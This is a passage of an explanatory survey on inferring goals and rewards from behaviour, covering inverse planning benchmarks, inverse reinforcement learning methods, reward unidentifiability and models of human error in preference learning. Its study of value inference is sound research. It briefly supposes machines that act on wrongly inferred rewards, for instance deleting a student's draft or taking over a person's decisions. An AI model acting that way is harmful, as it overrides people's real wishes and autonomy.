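With simulated agents, researchers can score inferences against the true goal. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 pedestrians on a map of a real campus, with 3,185 locations and 9,000 paths between them. Each pedestrian had their own favourite destinations and made 1,000 trips, always by a shortest route. The task was to predict the destination from part of a trip.

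The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. A perfect prediction scores 0, and spreading the probability evenly over all 3,185 locations scores almost 1. After a quarter of the trip, a standard Bayesian inverse planner scored 0.96, so it had learned very little. After 95% of the trip, it scored 0.42. HiVAE, the researchers' neural network, scored 0.10 at both points.

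HiVAE compresses the path and the map into three layers of internal variables, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. The full network predicted destinations better than versions with only one or two layers. But the researchers trained the layers only to reconstruct their input and predict the destination. Nothing in that training makes the "belief" layer represent what a pedestrian believes, and Doering and colleagues say that the layers are not explicitly grounded in actual mental states. A network can therefore predict goals very well without correctly describing the mental states behind them.

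It is also odd that HiVAE's score hardly improves as more of the path comes into view, since evidence in the small mazes accumulated with each step. Doering and colleagues suggest that the network uses what it has learned about past preferences, but also say it treats all agents identically. It is unclear how it could predict a particular pedestrian's destination so early.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) gave the task to four language models. Each model received a formal description of a situation, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions. It was correct if the true goal was among those it rated most likely. The paper compared the models with a method based on landmarks, which are actions an agent must take to reach a given goal. The method picks the goal with the largest share of its landmarks completed.

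These are the percentages of problems that the landmark method and three of the language models got right after seeing the whole plan:

| Task | Possible goals (average) | Actions seen (average) | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 2 | 5 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Driverlog (deliveries) | 7 | 22 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 46 |
| Blocks World | 20 | 15 | 100 | 99 | 77 | 41 |
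| Dock-Worker Robots | 7 | 52 | 93 | 93 | 54 | 25 |

GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, got every Campus problem right but only about half of the dock-worker robot problems. The goal was one step from the action in both cases, so depth cannot explain the difference. Missing evidence cannot explain most of it either, because the landmark method and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B found the right goal from the same actions 93% of the time. Gusmão and colleagues think that some models struggle to combine a long series of observations. Across all tasks, GPT-4o was right about 44% of the time when it saw a tenth of the actions and 45% when it saw all of them.

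Other systems combine a language model with inverse planning. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes what an agent might prefer and estimates how likely each action would be under each proposal. This could help with the first step of inverse planning, listing the possible goals, which is otherwise done by hand. *MindZero* (2026) includes a test closer to the original mazes, in which a model is given a person's movements through a grid and must infer, before the person has finished, which two coloured blocks they want to put together.

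### Why the mazes were easy

The mazes had very few possible goals. A blind guess is right half the time with two goals, but only about one time in 20 with the 20 or so goals in Blocks World. When there are more goals, more of them also share the start of a path. Given only a tenth of the actions, the landmark method was right 87% of the time on Campus but 44% in Blocks World. On the campus map with 3,185 locations, the inverse planner needed most of a trip before it did much better than an even guess.

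Observers of the mazes could also see every wall, so they could work out which routes the agent had turned down. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) gives some evidence of how much this kind of knowledge of the surroundings can matter. Its system, PDDL-MIND, combines GPT-4o with a formal description of the situation. On MMToM-QA, a test about what people believe and want, it answered 88.3% of the questions correctly, which is close to human accuracy. Without a domain description prepared in advance, the figure fell to 74.9%.

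Finally, the agents behaved sensibly. Baker and colleagues produced 78 food-truck scenarios but left five out of the analysis because no rational agent would have behaved that way. HiVAE's pedestrians never took a wrong turn. The less reliable an agent is, the less each move reveals about its goal. At β = 0, the dot in the earlier example would move at random, so its path would carry no information about its goal.

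The instructions in the 2009 experiments also described the dots as intelligent creatures with goals. An observer outside the laboratory would first have to decide whether the movement was directed at a goal at all. Baker and colleagues open that paper with a woman who is walking down a street, then stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind or finished an errand that nobody noticed, or she may just be moving erratically. Unlike the mazes, the street has no letters marking the places she might be going.

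## Rewards inferred from an optimal policy

In the mazes, the observer only had to choose among a few marked squares. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the larger problem of inferring rewards without such a list, where the observer has to consider every way of assigning rewards to the places an agent could go. Even an observer who sees everything a perfectly rational agent does usually can't fully determine the rewards, because many reward functions lead to the same actions. Depth doesn't cause this ambiguity, since the planner turns the reward directly into actions.

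### The optimality condition

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They asked which reward functions an agent could have if its policy is optimal. The observer knows how the environment works and, in the simplest version, what the agent does in every state.

Take a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent can go left or right. Going left from A leaves it in A, and once it reaches C it stays there. Each cell gives a fixed reward for every step the agent spends in it. The agent always goes right, and an observer can work out which rewards would explain this:

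1. Calculate the value of starting in each cell and always going right. For C this is R_C + 0.9R_C + 0.81R_C + …, or 10R_C. For B it is R_B + 9R_C, and for A it is R_A + 0.9R_B + 8.1R_C.
2. In each cell, compare the value of the cell that the agent enters by going right with the value of the cell it would enter by going left. The current cell's reward makes no difference, because the agent gets it either way.
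3. Keep the rewards for which going right is always at least as good.

In cell A, this requires R_A ≤ 0.1R_B + 0.9R_C. In cell B, it requires R_A + 0.9R_B ≤ 1.9R_C. Ng and Russell proved the general condition, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives by the same comparison. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

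R is the list of rewards, P_π and P_a are matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the values from step 1, and the subtraction makes the comparison in step 2.

A reward of 1 in C and 0 elsewhere meets the condition, but so does any constant reward, whatever the agent does. If every cell gives 1, for example, the agent collects a total of 10 wherever it goes, so every policy is optimal.

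Less obviously, the agent could get 2 in B, 1 in C and nothing in A, and still always go right. This agent likes B better than C, so an observer who took C to be its favourite cell would be wrong. It goes right because it can't stay in B and would have to pass through A to return there. Going on to C is worth 10, compared with 9.9 for going back.

Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the candidate rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they preferred rewards that made the observed action much better than the next best one, and rewards that were small and mostly zero. A number λ sets the weight of the second preference.

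If rewards in the corridor must lie between −1 and 1, the method gives these answers:

| λ | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent behaves identically in all three rows. Whether it seems to dislike A depends on a number that the observer chose.

### Matching an expert without finding the reward

An observer who only wants to perform as well as an expert doesn't need to find the expert's true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a policy that earns about as much reward as the expert's policy under the expert's unknown reward function. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, the features might include hitting another car and being in the middle lane, and the weights are how much the driver cares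 about each.

The method relies on feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature under a policy. If the features are the three cells of the corridor, an agent that starts in A and always goes right has feature expectations of 1, 0.9 and 8.1. Multiplying each number by its feature's weight and adding the results gives the agent's total reward. Any other policy with the same feature expectations would earn the same total, whatever the weights.

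The algorithm finds such a policy in steps:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, the observer can pick one policy from the collection or choose among several at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to the expert's. If the remaining distance is at most ε, the observer's total reward differs from the expert's by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the true weights add up to no more than 1. This works even if the expert is imperfect, but the features must cover what the expert cares about, and the possible loss grows with what they leave out.

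Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward function. The weights in step 2 are used only to find the next policy, so the method can succeed completely at imitation and still be wrong about what the expert wants.

### Probabilities over reward functions

An observer can give each candidate reward function a probability instead of choosing one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) does this with Bayes' rule, using the Boltzmann rule for the probability of each action. The observer can use this method even after seeing only a few actions, and even if the expert sometimes makes mistakes.

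In one of their examples, an agent keeps returning to a state where it may, by chance, stay or move to either of two others. A high reward in any of the three states would explain why it returns. A probability distribution over rewards preserves this uncertainty, which a single best estimate would hide.

The prior, the probability of each reward function before any observation, can reflect different expectations about the agent. Under a uniform prior, all rewards within a range are equally likely. If the agent probably cares about only a few states, the observer can use a prior concentrated near zero. For a task with a definite goal, the observer might expect each reward to be either very low or very high.

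Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. The earlier method gives the most probable reward function when the observer knows the full optimal policy and uses a particular prior that favours rewards near zero. The preference for small rewards is therefore an assumption about what agents are like. Stating this assumption as a prior makes it easier to question, but more data can't correct it if the competing reward functions predict the same behaviour.

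There are usually too many reward functions to check one by one, so the researchers wrote a sampling algorithm called PolicyWalk. It starts from a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change. If the old policy is no longer optimal under the new function, the algorithm updates the policy. It then accepts the change with a probability that depends on how well the new function fits the data and the prior. Over time, it visits probable reward functions more often than improbable ones, and the average of those it visits is the estimate. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a successor, ValueWalk, and compares the two on several control tasks.

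Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents with known rewards, in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states. One kind of agent had not quite finished learning, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method. Neither kind of agent was fully optimal, so the comparison favours a method that allows for mistakes.

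### Maximum entropy

Many different policies, or mixtures of policies, can have the same feature expectations, so matching an expert's features leaves another choice open. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the probability distribution over whole paths that has the highest entropy among those that match the expert's average features. This distribution favours some paths over others only as far as the features require. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form:

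P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

Here f(path) lists how much of each feature the path contains, θ lists the weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and a path whose reward is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

To find the weights, the algorithm repeats a loop:

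1. Start with any weights.
2. Work backwards from the ends of the paths, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that continue from each state.
3. Use these sums to calculate the probability of each action in each state.
4. Work forwards from the starting state to calculate how often an agent with these probabilities would visit each state.
5. Calculate the expected feature totals and subtract them from the expert's.
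6. Move the weights in the direction of the difference and return to step 2, until the totals match.

Suppose a driver has two routes to work, one with one left turn and the other with three, and takes the route with one turn 73% of the time. The driver averages 1.54 left turns per trip. With a weight of 0, the model gives both routes equal probability and averages 2, so the driver's average minus the model's is −0.46. If the algorithm adds this difference to the weight, the model's average falls to 1.57. Further rounds bring the weight to about −0.5 per left turn, where the averages match.

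The maximum entropy model differs from the Boltzmann rule, which applies to one action at a time. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Under the Boltzmann rule, the driver first chooses between two equally good roads, so the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each. If a driver takes each route a third of the time, the maximum entropy model implies that the driver values them equally, whereas the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 implies that the shared road is worth 0.69 more than the separate one.

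Ziebart and colleagues applied their model to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whom they tracked by GPS for 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road map had over 300,000 segments, which the researchers described with 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and numbers of sharp turns. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Each model received the start and destination of a trip and predicted the route:

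| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance right |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum margin model chooses costs that make the drivers' actual routes clearly better than the alternatives. All the models with learned costs did better than one that assumed drivers only want to save time, so the drivers' choices seem to contain information about other preferences. But the scores measure how well each model predicts routes, so a different set of costs that led to the same routes would have scored just as well. The researchers also learned one set of weights for all 25 drivers, which may not describe what any one of them wanted.

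### Potential shaping

Some reward functions that look very different lead to exactly the same behaviour. Suppose the corridor task now ends when the agent enters C, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering C and 0 for every other move. Going right is then worth 1 from B and 0.9 from A.

Now assign each cell a number called its potential, 0 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C. For each move, add 0.9 times the potential of the new cell and subtract the potential of the old one:

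| Move | Old reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 | 4.5 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 | −4 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 | −5 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |

Going right is still optimal under the new rewards, although an observer who saw only those rewards might think that the agent loves B and dreads C. From A, going right gives 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9, the same as before. From B, it gives −4, while going back to A and then right again gives −5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −4.19. The agent can't gain by going back and forth either, because the discounted −5 for returning to A exactly cancels the 4.5 for entering B.

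Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell gave the general formula in 1999:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be 0 where the task ends. Along any path, the amount added for entering a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. Potential shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount.

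Observing an agent that makes mistakes doesn't help tell the two reward functions apart. Shaping changes the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, and the Boltzmann rule depends only on the differences between those values, so a noisy agent would make the same mistakes with the same probabilities under both reward functions.

### Strong wants and reliable choices

The driver who took the better route 73% of the time illustrates another ambiguity. Under the Boltzmann rule, that percentage fits a difference in worth of 1 with β = 1 or a difference of 0.5 with β = 2. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the difference in worth, so observing more choices wouldn't separate the two factors.

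The maximum entropy formula sets β to 1, which is just a choice of units. The formula is still fine for predicting the driver's next trip. If β is the same for two kinds of turn, it can also show that the driver minds one twice as much as the other. But it can't show whether one driver cares more about left turns than another, because a careless driver with a strong preference may behave just like a careful driver with a weak one. If β also varies between situations, or people make mistakes that the rule doesn't describe, even comparisons within one person become doubtful.

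### The exact limits

Skalse and Abate characterise the remaining ambiguity for optimal agents, Boltzmann-rational agents, and agents that follow maximum causal entropy, a version of the maximum entropy model for environments where actions have uncertain outcomes. Their results describe what any algorithm can learn from unlimited data if its model of the agent is correct.

For a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β, a short calculation gives the answer. Two reward functions lead to the same choice probabilities exactly when, in each state, the values of all the actions differ by a common amount. If that amount is Φ(s), then subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of each action gives:

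E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

E is the average over the next states the action may lead to. The reward is therefore identifiable except for potential shaping and how it is spread over an action's possible outcomes. The same holds for maximum causal entropy with a known noise level.

The second ambiguity matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a taxi driver regularly takes a road that is clear half the time. The driver's reward may be 1 whether or not the road is clear, or it may be 2 when the road is clear and 0 when it is jammed. The average is 1 in both cases, so the driver's choices are the same. If the road were clear 90% of the time, the averages would be 1 and 1.8, and the two reward functions might favour different routes. Skalse and Abate note that earlier analyses missed this kind of ambiguity because they didn't let rewards depend on the next state.

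An optimal agent reveals even less. A reward function R₂ gives the same set of optimal actions exactly when some function V of the states satisfies:

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] ≤ V(s)

The two sides must be equal for the optimal actions and unequal for all the others. V is the value of each state under the new rewards. The observer learns which actions are worse than optimal, but not how much worse. In the corridor, the reward for going back from B to A could be −5 or −500, and the agent would go right either way. A Boltzmann-rational agent's mistakes would show how much worse those actions are, so an observer with a correct model can learn more from an imperfect agent than from a perfect one.

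### Changing the environment

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguities that no experiment can remove from those that remain only because the observer has seen too few environments. They consider rewards that depend only on the state, in environments that never end. There, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which are the same rewards shifted and rescaled. A constant reward also remains possible after any number of experiments, because every policy is optimal for it. They therefore require a method to find the true reward, up to shifting and rescaling, only when that reward is not constant.

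The remaining ambiguity can shrink when the agent acts in a different environment. In the corridor that never ends, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 in the three cells and rewards of 0, 2 and 1 both explained why the agent always went right. If the observer now lets the agent stay in B, an agent with rewards of 0, 0 and 1 still goes on to C. With rewards of 0, 2 and 1 it stays, because staying in B for good is worth 20 and going on to C is worth only 11.

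If the observer can choose any transition probabilities, Amin and Singh show that the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically. A simple example suggests why so few can be enough. With rewards scaled so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1, the observer can offer the agent a choice between staying in state B permanently and a gamble that puts it permanently in the best state with probability 0.5 and otherwise in the worst. If the agent prefers the gamble, the reward in B is below 0.5, and the next gamble can offer a probability of 0.25. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices determine the reward to within a thousandth.

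An experimenter can rearrange a mouse's maze or ask a driver to cross different terrain, but can't create every possible environment. For such cases, Amin and Singh propose repeatedly choosing the available environment that should provide the most information, and they prove that this is close to the best strategy. Their results assume that the agent acts optimally in every new environment, but a mouse in an unfamiliar maze may not know the way.

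Observing the agent in new environments doesn't rule out rewards produced by potential shaping if rewards can depend on both the old state and the new one. In the version of the corridor that ends at C, the shaped reward for staying in B would be 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. Staying for one step and then going right would be worth −4.1, and going right at once would be worth −4, so the agent would still go right. An observer can rule out the shaped rewards by assuming that a reward depends only on the state, but that assumption doesn't come from the agent's behaviour.

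Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied noisy agents whose rewards depend on the state and action but not on the next state. According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity in this setting too. They also considered observing an agent with the same rewards under two discount factors. This works because a shaping that cancels out at one discount factor doesn't cancel out at another. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent with the original corridor rewards still goes right, but an agent with the shaped rewards never enters C, because going from B to C is worth −4 and going back and forth between A and B forever is worth about −3.67. It is difficult to find a person whose patience has changed by a known amount while their wants stayed the same.

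### When the ambiguity matters

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the aim is to imitate an agent in the surroundings where the observer watched it. A machine in the corridor would move right under either the original or the shaped rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function has to match what the demonstrator wanted if it is used to understand a person's preferences, but not if it is used for imitation.

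Inferred rewards are useful for transfer as well as imitation. Abbeel and Ng, like Ramachandran and Amir, give transfer as an advantage of learning a reward function instead of copying actions, because a machine can use the reward to compute a new policy when the environment changes. But if the machine has chosen the wrong reward from the candidates, the new policy can be harmful.

Suppose an observer of the corridor that ends at C wrongly assumes that rewards depend only on the cell the agent enters. The observer settles on −5 for A, 4.5 for B and −4 for C. These rewards explain every move the agent makes, so nothing in the original corridor would reveal the error. If the corridor is then changed so that an agent can stay in B, a machine with the inferred rewards would stay there, collecting 4.5 at every step, and never enter C, the only cell the original agent wanted to reach.

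Even without a change of environment, the ambiguity can matter if the agent doesn't discount exponentially. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* shows that, for any non-exponential discounting, the agent's behaviour is generally not enough to identify the correct optimal policy. The paper focuses on hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of 1/(1 + kt) and fits human behaviour better than exponential discounting.

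In the paper's example, such an agent with k = 1 can buy a gym membership (reward −1), exercise (−16) and then receive a benefit (30). Before buying, it values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it buys the membership. Once it has the membership, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

A person who didn't foresee this change of mind would buy the membership and never exercise. Someone who gets a reward of 1 from owning a membership, and only 10 from the benefits of exercise, would do the same. An observer who saw only the purchase and the unused membership couldn't tell which of them would be glad if a friend dragged them to the gym.

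## Preferences of people who make mistakes

The gym member who never exercises may be making a mistake, so her preferences are hard to infer. An observer who assumes she is rational, or rational apart from random noise, will conclude that she prefers to stay at home, since noise can't explain why she makes the same choice every night. In general, an observer has to decide which of a person's actions are mistakes before inferring what the person wants, and can't tell this from the actions alone.

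### A complete record of behaviour

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described this difficulty in his essay *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. This version is "easy" because the observer has all the behavioural data there could ever be, but Christiano thinks the general problem is still far from solved.

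A machine could imitate the person using only the table. If it followed the gym member's table, it would buy a membership and not use it. To do better than her, it would need to know which entries are mistakes. More accurate predictions wouldn't help, because perfect predictions would include her mistakes too. Christiano therefore regards the model of a person's mistakes as the central part of inverse reinforcement learning. That model determines which behaviour a machine should copy and which it should correct.

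Simple models of error have worked in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational. Christiano doubts that these models would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that there is a good answer to what a "perfect" version of a person would do. If we asked what the human brain optimises, the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what the observer wanted to know.

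### Five explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a formal version of this worry. They model a person as a pair (p, R), where p is the planner and R is the reward function. The pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line, because a planner can return π for every reward function.

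Each of these pairs fits everything that the gym member does:

| Planner | Reward | What a machine would do to maximise this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Makes good plans but gives in to temptation | Being fit is worth the effort | Get her to the gym |
| Does what the planner above would do for the opposite reward | Being fit is bad and effort is good | Work against her fitness |
| Ignores the reward and always returns her actual behaviour | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
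| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep her habits as they are |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stop her from doing whatever she does |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. Watching her in other environments wouldn't rule them out, because all five explanations can be extended to fit whatever she does there. When an agent is perfectly rational, watching it in other environments can resolve some of the ambiguity that remains.

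Acting on the wrong pair can lose a lot of reward. Suppose a machine decides whether she goes to the gym tonight, and all it knows is that one option has a reward of 1 and the other −1. A wrong choice loses 2, the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, whichever option is better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no policy can guarantee to do better than this, because for every policy there is some reward function that makes its expected loss at least half of the worst possible loss. The bound covers every reward function, including ones that no human has, so it applies only to an observer who assumes nothing about people.

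Even a machine that was sure what an irrational person wanted would pose a problem, because it could often get them more of it by taking over their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their notation cannot yet express a person's interest in deciding for themselves.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The degenerate pairs look contrived, so it's natural to hope that a preference for simple explanations would exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue as follows:

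1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for the behaviour itself.
2. Another short instruction turns the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, for example, the instruction is "give 1 for the action that the policy takes and 0 for the rest".
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest pair of all.

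This shows that the degenerate pairs are simple, but it doesn't rule out that the correct pair is even simpler, and so more probable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If building a degenerate pair from the correct one took 20 extra bits of instructions, the correct pair would be about a million times as probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the claim that the correct pair is much longer than the simplest one. This is a conjecture, and their evidence for it is informal. A correct planner has to specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A degenerate pair can reproduce the purchases without describing this bias separately.

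One possible reply is that the shortest description of a person's behaviour might already contain their wants and biases, since these produced the behaviour. Describing the correct pair would then take little extra information. This depends on how far the brain keeps wants and planning separate, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The argument about the opposite reward is stronger because it doesn't need the conjecture. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner undo the reversal makes a program only slightly longer. The resulting pair contains the same biases and is about as simple as the correct pair, but it implies that the person wants the opposite of everything they want.

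### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result fails in a language where the single symbol "0" stands for the correct planner and reward and every other pair needs a very long program. They therefore limit the result to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as choosing the largest number from a list or reversing a sign, have short programs. Most ordinary programming languages meet this condition, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

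The choice of language usually matters less as data accumulate, because switching languages changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount, which enough evidence can outweigh. Here more data never favours one pair over another, because all the pairs fit the evidence perfectly. An observer could choose a language in which human-like pairs are short, but this would add an assumption about people that didn't come from their behaviour.

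Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, because that planner takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails too, since a reward of 0 and a greedy planner are both very simple. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but an observer could then use one of these pairs in some situations and another in the rest, in whatever proportion met the requirement.

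Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The practical question is how strong these assumptions have to be.

### Assuming particular mistakes

One approach is to assume that people make certain known mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and for the changes of mind that come with hyperbolic discounting.

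The researchers distinguish naive agents, who don't foresee such changes of mind, from sophisticated agents, who do. In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. A rational agent who wanted donuts would have gone to a nearer branch. If Alice is naive, her route makes sense, because she preferred the café until the donuts were close. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

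The model gives each combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise a starting probability and updates all of them together with Bayes' rule. In one test, an agent chose donuts twice and took the long detour to the café once. From these choices, the model inferred a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café trip only as noise.

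Fifty people judged the same three trips, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so the true split may be even. This is weak evidence that people allow for temptation when they infer preferences, as the model does. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation for both Alice's and Beth's routes. Like the maze experiments, these experiments compare a model with observers' judgments, not with anyone's actual preferences.

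An observer who assumes the wrong mistake can badly misjudge what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who only knew about hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine that acted on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

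### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such errors by having a neural network learn the planner. They simulated 12 kinds of agent in small grid worlds. Six always took the action that seemed best to them. These were an optimal agent, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and two hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. The other six were noisy versions of the same agents.

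The researchers assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out the pair with the opposite reward, so they added information in two ways. One method trained the planner on tasks where the reward was known, then used it to infer the rewards in other tasks. The other trained the planner to act optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour.

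The table shows the average share of the maximum reward that a machine earned when it planned with the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal agent's actions after the walls moved.

| Source of the planner | Noise-free agents | Noisy agents | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 60% |
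| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 62% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 64% |
| Learned with the rewards, no special start | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planning algorithm, not learned | 96% | 48% | 26% |

The fifth row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The network could learn any planner and any rewards, and it predicted behaviour better than every other method, but its rewards were almost useless. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah explained that random rewards would also have earned about zero on average, since positive and negative rewards were roughly balanced. The exact algorithm made the worst predictions but inferred the best rewards for noise-free agents. (Often several actions were equally good, so even an observer who knew the rewards could mispredict which one the agent would take.) An observer therefore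 can't use predictive accuracy to check whether an inferred reward is right.

Learning the planner helped most when the agents were noisy. For noise-free agents, the network's approximation errors outweighed the benefit of adapting to the agents' biases, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the approach needs better networks. It also depends on assumptions the researchers made before seeing any behaviour, since starting with a near-optimal planner raised the reward earned from 3% to about 86%.

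Tasks with known rewards are also hard to find for real people. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning. A rational person should therefore value two tickets twice as much as one, even if they would value a second million less than the first. But people who misjudge probabilities may not value the tickets this way, so this method still assumes some rationality.

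### What mistakes can reveal

A mistake can help an observer infer a person's preferences if the observer understands the mistake. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with various biases and gave the observer the correct model of each. In one small world, an agent could take a detour to a reward of 4 or go to a nearby reward worth either 1 or nothing. A rational agent took the detour in both cases, so its path revealed nothing about the nearby reward. A short-sighted agent went to the nearby reward when it was worth 1, so its path revealed whether that reward was worth anything.

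The researchers found the same effect with a simulated driver who might have any of four reward functions, so the observer needed 2 bits to identify the right one. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead gave the observer about 1 bit, and watching one who planned five steps ahead gave about 0.8 bits. A driver who planned seven steps ahead gave almost no information, because all four reward functions led to similar driving. Drivers who planned less far ahead drove differently depending on their rewards, and left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

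In the random environments that Chan and colleagues tested, every type of bias except one based on loss aversion had at least one setting that was more informative than rationality. Many other settings made inference worse. The advantage also depends on knowing the bias. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality could make worse inferences than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the starting probabilities. For example, if a short-sighted agent takes a small reward because it never considers a larger one further away, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

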